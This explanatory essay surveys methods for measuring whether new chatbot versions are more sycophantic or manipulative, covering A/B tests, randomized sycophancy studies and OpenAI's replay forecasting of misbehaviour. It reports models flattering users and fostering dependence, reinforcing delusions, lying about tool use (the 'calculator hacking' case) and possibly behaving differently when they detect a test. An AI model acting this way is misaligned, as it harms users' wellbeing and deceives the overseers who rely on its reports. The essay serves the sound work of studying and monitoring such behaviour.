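If a new version raised the rate of cases from 0.07% to 0.08%, a test with 50,000 people per group would find about 35 cases under the old version and 40 under the new one, and chance alone often produces a gap of five. The rise would still matter a great deal. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so an extra 0.01% would be at least 80,000 people a week. A test large enough to detect the rise reliably would need 2.4 million people, which is only 0.3% of those users. OpenAI could run a test of that size, but a small company or a university could not.

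The required sample is probably larger. If assignment changes the version for only 55% of people, as in the example above, the difference between the groups shrinks and each group needs about 3.8 million people.

Classifier mistakes have a similar effect. OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. Suppose half of the flagged 0.07% are false positives, and a new version raises the number of real cases by a seventh. The flagged rate then rises only to 0.075%, and detecting that increase takes about 4.5 million people per group. This assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes with both versions. If the new version writes in a mystical style that the classifier mistakes for a sign of delusion, the flagged rate will rise even if users' mental health does not change.

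### Using uneven improvements within one version

Some companies won't keep anyone on an old model for long, because maintaining two versions is expensive and they believe the new one is better. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) proposes a method for Google and others to use when everyone gets an update at once. A model may be much better at some tasks than at others, so people who use the same version experience different levels of quality, and the method relies on these differences.

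The method calculates the share of each person's use that went to each task during the first few weeks of the data, and keeps those shares fixed. It multiplies each share by the current version's quality score for that task and adds up the results. It then subtracts the average for all users of that version, which removes anything that affected everyone at launch, such as an advertising campaign. Finally, it tests whether people who experience higher quality are active on more days.

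Fixing the shares prevents a form of reverse causation. If a new version is better at coding and people respond by coding more, their current shares partly reflect the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

Tribbia tested the method on simulated data for 100,000 people over 26 weeks, with a known effect built in. It recovered 81% to 88% of the effect on active days, compared with 63% for an analysis that ignored versions and 62% for one that used current shares. A correction for error in the shares raised the estimate to 102%. The results were less consistent for other outcomes. The method overestimated the effect on quitting the service by 36% even before the correction.

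The simulation can't test the most important assumption, that people who prefer different tasks would otherwise be similarly active once the analyst has accounted for their subscription type and earlier activity. The assumption matters because the method uses levels of quality and not just changes. In the simulated data, quality rose from 3.50 to 4.41 for coding and from 2.79 to 3.77 for creative writing between the first and last versions. Someone who spends 80% of her time on coding and 20% on writing therefore experiences higher quality than someone who does the reverse, by 0.43 points under the first version and 0.38 under the last. Because programmers always experience higher quality, an analyst using this method can wrongly attribute their activity to the model's quality if they become more active for some other reason. Tribbia notes that an equal improvement in every task would leave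 these differences between users in place.

An analyst could adapt the method to study manipulation by replacing quality with sycophancy and active days with an outcome such as a survey measure of dependence. But the assumption would be much harder to defend, because Claude's sycophancy was most common in conversations about spirituality and relationships, and people in trouble probably talk about relationships more than others do. They would have both the highest exposure and the worst outcomes even if sycophancy had no effect.

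Using only changes in exposure would be safer. Suppose an update raises the sycophancy rate from 10% to 30% for relationship advice and leaves it at 2% for coding. Exposure rises by 10 percentage points for someone who spends half her time on relationships and half on coding, but by only 1 point for someone who spends 5% of her time on relationships and the rest on coding. If dependence rises more among people like the first user after this update, but not after earlier updates that left sycophancy unchanged, that would be reasonable evidence of an effect. The method would still miss an assistant that flatters only a few susceptible people within a topic, because it assigns the same sycophancy rate to everyone who discusses that topic. For manipulation, it is better suited to choosing which updates to test in an experiment than to replacing the experiment.

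### Assigning people to a sycophantic assistant

Researchers can test the effect of sycophancy most directly by randomly assigning who receives it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants considered real or hypothetical conflicts, such as going to an ex's art show without telling a partner. Some got replies that took their side, and others got replies from chatbots the researchers had modified to be less agreeable.

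In one study, people who got sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right (by 1.08 points on the study's scale) and were less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.53 points). They also rated the replies as better (by 0.38 points) and were more likely to say they would use the assistant again (by 0.51 points). An A/B test that recorded only the last two measures would have favoured the sycophantic version. The increase in feeling right was larger among people who already had a favourable attitude to AI. No other difference between kinds of people remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

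Those experiments measured immediate reactions. A longer one, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks in early 2026. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do some damage.

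At the end of the study, people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their social lives than those in the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were more willing to ask friends and family for personal advice than to ask the assistant, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory. The groups did not differ significantly in time spent with other people, intellectual humility or emotional well-being.

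Throughout the three weeks, the sycophantic group rated their conversations as more helpful and felt better after them. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. As with the GPT-4o update, measures of what people like in the moment would have favoured the version with the worse effect on their social satisfaction.

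About 16% of the people assigned to an assistant didn't complete all 12 conversations, but the share was similar across the three styles, so dropout is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The effects on the study's main outcomes were not significantly larger among people with weaker social networks. This is some evidence against the idea that sycophancy harms only isolated people, although the sample was too small to detect a severe effect on one person in a thousand.

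These experiments support the claim that sycophancy itself has an effect, but they don't establish how large an effect any real update had. The neutral assistant in the three-week study was unusually neutral because the researchers used a second model call to remove validating language that the model added by default. Two successive versions of ChatGPT may differ much less than the assistants compared in the study. To apply the results to an update, an analyst also needs to know how much more sycophantic the new version is than the old one when people send both the same messages.

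## Replaying the same conversations with different versions

Researchers can use replay to compare how two versions of an assistant answer the same messages, without involving live users. They take the openings of recorded conversations, have each version write the next reply, and grade both sets of replies in the same way. This removes self-selection from the comparison, because both versions answer the same people at the same point in the same conversation.

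### From a recorded opening to a flagged rate

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used replay to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after its release. They call the new model X and the model already in use Y, and proceed in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
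3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and calculate the share of replies it flags.
5. After X's release, run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the results with the forecast.

X→Y means version X's replies to openings from conversations with version Y. The flagged rate for those replies is r(X→Y), and the flagged rate for X in real use is r(X).

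### Separating behaviour from context mix

With this notation, and assuming for now that the simulation is perfect, an analyst can split the change in the flagged rate between two versions:

r(X) − r(Y) = [r(X→Y) − r(Y→Y)] + [r(X→X) − r(X→Y)]

The difference in the first bracket is due to behaviour, because only the model changes, and the difference in the second is due to the context mix, because only the openings change.

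In the earlier example of May and June, personal conversations rose from 10% to 15% of the total and their flagged rate rose from 4% to 5%, which took the overall rate from 0.58% to 0.92%. Suppose a new version came out on 1 June, and the grader flags 0.68% of its replies to the openings of May's conversations. The change in behaviour then accounts for 0.10 percentage points of the rise, and the change in context mix accounts for the other 0.24.

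Reweighting gave the same answer only because the categories "personal" and "task" captured every difference that mattered in that example. Replay doesn't need categories because the new version answers the exact text of May's openings, including any that describe a suicidal crisis.

The split depends on which openings the analyst uses. If the old version answers June's openings, the grader will flag 0.77% of its replies, which makes the behaviour part 0.15 percentage points and the context part 0.19. The two splits differ because the new version is worse in the conversations that became more common. An analyst should run the replay in both directions and report both results.

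Having the old version answer its own openings again is useful, even though its real replies are in the logs, because a simulation never matches the real product exactly. If the grader flags 0.58% of the old version's real replies and only 0.50% of its regenerated ones, comparing the new version's regenerated replies with the old version's real ones will make the new version look better than it is.

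### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final forecasts after its release but before looking at the real rates. The other forecasts were retrospective.

The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.6 that error rates on these difficult prompts don't represent average traffic. Both methods were available in 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

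In the five cases where only one method was right, that method was replay. But three of the five concerned extremism, where no version had failed on the difficult prompts, so those prompts couldn't predict a change. When small changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

A forecast that nothing will change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

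OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies might typically turn out to be 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The rate had been 11.0 per 100,000 replies under GPT-5.2. Replay predicted a fall to 1.7, but the actual rate was 35.2.

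Models are also less likely to recognise a replayed conversation as a test than an invented test question. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and nearly all of the conventional tests. A model that flatters people only in conversations it classifies as real would therefore be more likely to do so in a replay than in a conventional test.

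### Imperfect simulation and shifted contexts

To find the source of their errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own deployment (5.4→5.4). The model and the kind of opening are the same as in real use, so any gap between this simulated rate and the real rate must come from the simulation. Any gap between 5.4→5.4 and GPT-5.4's rate on openings from GPT-5.2's deployment (5.4→5.2) comes from the openings. The two errors can partly cancel.

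Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search run today may return different pages from the same search in January.

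For at least one kind of misbehaviour, the same model's rate differed by about 2.5 times depending on which of two successive deployments the conversation openings came from. Chance may explain part of that difference if the misbehaviour was very rare. Still, a flagged rate that doubles after a release is weak evidence that the new model behaves worse, unless someone has checked whether the openings changed too.

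Contexts also shift while a version is in use. This may help explain why the median category varied more within one deployment than between adjacent ones, though OpenAI's updates to system prompts may also have contributed. Williams and colleagues suggest taking openings from the most recent traffic. An analyst could also send one fixed set of openings through the live product every week. Because the openings stay the same, any change larger than chance would come from the company's adjustments.

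### The category closest to manipulation

None of the 20 categories measures sycophancy. One covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Another, "emotional reliance", covers replies that encourage harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation in the user's relationship with the assistant.

Replay predicted emotional reliance poorly. It forecast a fall from 12.6 per 100,000 replies under GPT-5.2 to 10.6 under GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 32.1. Shifted contexts never produced an error above about 2.5-fold, so they can't explain all of this threefold error. The 92% figure excludes this category because OpenAI had no comparable set of difficult prompts for it. The category combines manipulation with other ways of encouraging dependence, so the rise isn't evidence of more manipulation in particular.

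Replay should work better for sycophancy, which is far more common. OpenAI says the method could apply to any property of a model, so an analyst would only need to add a suitable grader. By the formula used above for A/B tests, distinguishing a sycophancy rate of 9% from one of 11% takes about 3,500 replies from each version, whereas the test for rare signs of psychosis needed over a million people per group. But OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

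### Scripted conversations and the complaints about GPT-4o

Researchers without access to logs can write the user's side of a conversation themselves and send it to several versions of a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* used this method to examine complaints that GPT-4o's successors were cold. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations of ten messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to the assistant. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each went through every conversation five times. Each model saw its own earlier replies, but the user's messages stayed the same whatever the model wrote.

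An automated grader gave the three models almost the same average score for empathy: 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 out of 10. Scores for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, but scores for the safety of advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In a script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis score dropped to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

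These results are some evidence against the idea that newer models are less empathetic. But all three models had a median empathy score of 9, which left little room for a difference. The researchers' own company makes the grader, and nobody has yet checked its scores against human ratings. The study also didn't include the full GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025. People who called the new models cold may have been missing GPT-4o's humour, enthusiasm or flattery, which a clinical measure of empathy isn't designed to capture.

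### The app and the developer interface

Most outside researchers send messages through an application programming interface (API), as the empathy study did, instead of testing the app that the public uses. An API lets software developers use a model directly. The app may add its own system prompt, safety filters and memory, or send some messages to a different model.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same messages to four assistants by both routes. They used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 1,000 pairs of posts describing the same conflict from opposite sides. They measured four forms of social sycophancy, such as validating a user who deserves criticism or telling both sides of a conflict that they are not at fault. The table gives the average across the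 four forms.

| | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek had the largest single difference. It told both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault in 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43.0% in the app. Klem and Peters could not determine which features of the apps caused the differences.

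Replaying conversations through the API correctly measures the difference between versions in an app only if the app changes every version's sycophancy by the same amount. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that the change varies between versions. They had another language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and ran 14 conversations of 20 turns with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, through the API and again in ChatGPT. According to Klem and Peters, GPT-4o's average sycophancy score in that study was 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 scored 0.77 and 0.78. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was therefore 1.21 points through the API and 0.88 in the app. An analyst with only the API results would have overstated the app's improvement by more than a third, although these figures are imprecise because each condition had only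 14 conversations.

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In an August 2025 test of GPT-5 through the API, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October with the same prompts and model name, helpful behaviour was far more common. An outsider who replays an old conversation may therefore not be testing the model that people used at the time.

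Outside researchers also need conversation openings to replay. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took them from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, 63.9% of predictions based on replies to WildChat openings correctly identified which of two GPT-5 versions would misbehave less often, compared with 50% for guessing. But OpenAI generated these replies with its full safety software, which outsiders using the API may not have. The openings are also short, and about two thirds of those in Sheahan and Carroll's sample contain at most two user messages.

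### Long openings and memory

Replaying only short openings can make a version look less sycophantic than it is for regular users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot for two weeks, and they sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten new requests for advice, each based on a situation where Reddit readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

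Each model answered the requests with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short profile of the student drawn from that history, similar to an assistant's memory. The changes below are in percentage points.

| | Sycophantic with no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
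| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

With no context, Gemini was the least sycophantic of the five models and scored 11 points better than GPT-5.1. With memory profiles, its sycophancy rate would be around 75%, far above GPT-5.1's. If two versions of one assistant differed in this way, a replay of short openings would favour the version that is more sycophantic with memory profiles.

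Conversation length alone seems to increase sycophancy in some models. Conversations that contained nothing about the user raised it by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini. Jain and colleagues generated all the chat histories with GPT-4.1 Mini and built the memory profiles with a simple method from earlier research, so the effects in commercial products may be larger or smaller. A company replaying its own logs can avoid much of this uncertainty by including the full conversation and whatever the assistant had stored about the user at the time.

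### Openings shaped by an older version

The drawback of long openings is that the new version reads the older version's replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. In a December 2025 post on users' well-being, Anthropic describes giving newer Claude models a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes Opus's low rate to training that made it push back less than Haiku. Yet both models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1 in new conversations with a simulated user, which test whether a model avoids sycophancy rather than whether it recovers from it.

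The way an analyst chooses openings can also create an apparent improvement. Suppose an old version has a 50% chance of giving a sycophantic reply to each of 1,000 openings, and the analyst keeps only the conversations in which it did, about 500. If the same version answers those openings again, about 250 of the replies will be sycophantic, so sycophancy will seem to have halved even though the model hasn't changed.

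Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice. Having the old version write new replies to the same openings removes the error in the example. But openings chosen because the old version was sycophantic still overrepresent its weaknesses and leave out conversations in which only the new version would flatter. A random sample of openings, as in OpenAI's method, avoids both problems.

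Even a random sample reflects how people responded to the old version. In the same study, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those without pushback. Suppose users push back in 20% of conversations with the old version and 40% with a new version, because the new one disagrees more bluntly. If the new version is just as sycophantic as the old one both with and without pushback, the sycophancy rate in real use would still rise from 10.8% to 12.6%. Replaying the old openings would show no change, because the users in them were responding to the gentler version.

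Researchers can test how much it matters which version shaped a conversation's opening by replaying openings from both versions. If the new version is more sycophantic than the old one on both sets, the result doesn't depend on which version shaped them. Replaying only first messages provides a further check, since neither version has replied yet, but it can't show how a version behaves later in a conversation.

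### One reply at a time

OpenAI's method regenerates a single reply. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but many of their categories, such as lying about tools, can occur entirely within one reply. Influence can build up more slowly. An assistant might ask a lonely user another personal question each evening, and no single question would look wrong to a grader.

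Where the analyst cuts the conversation can also change the result. In Kirgis and colleagues' conversations in ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and GPT-5 near the end, so replaying short openings would favour GPT-4o and replaying long ones would favour GPT-5. Letting a simulated user continue the conversation reveals such patterns, but the two versions soon receive different messages, and the simulated user may not react as a person would.

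Replay can show how a model behaves but not how its replies affect people, because the person in the recorded conversation never reads the new reply. For example, replaying Claude conversations from early 2025 with Claude 4 could show whether that release contributed to the rise in flagged conversations around June, but it couldn't show whether anyone believed or did anything different as a result. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked, and suggests interviewing people after Claude has advised them.
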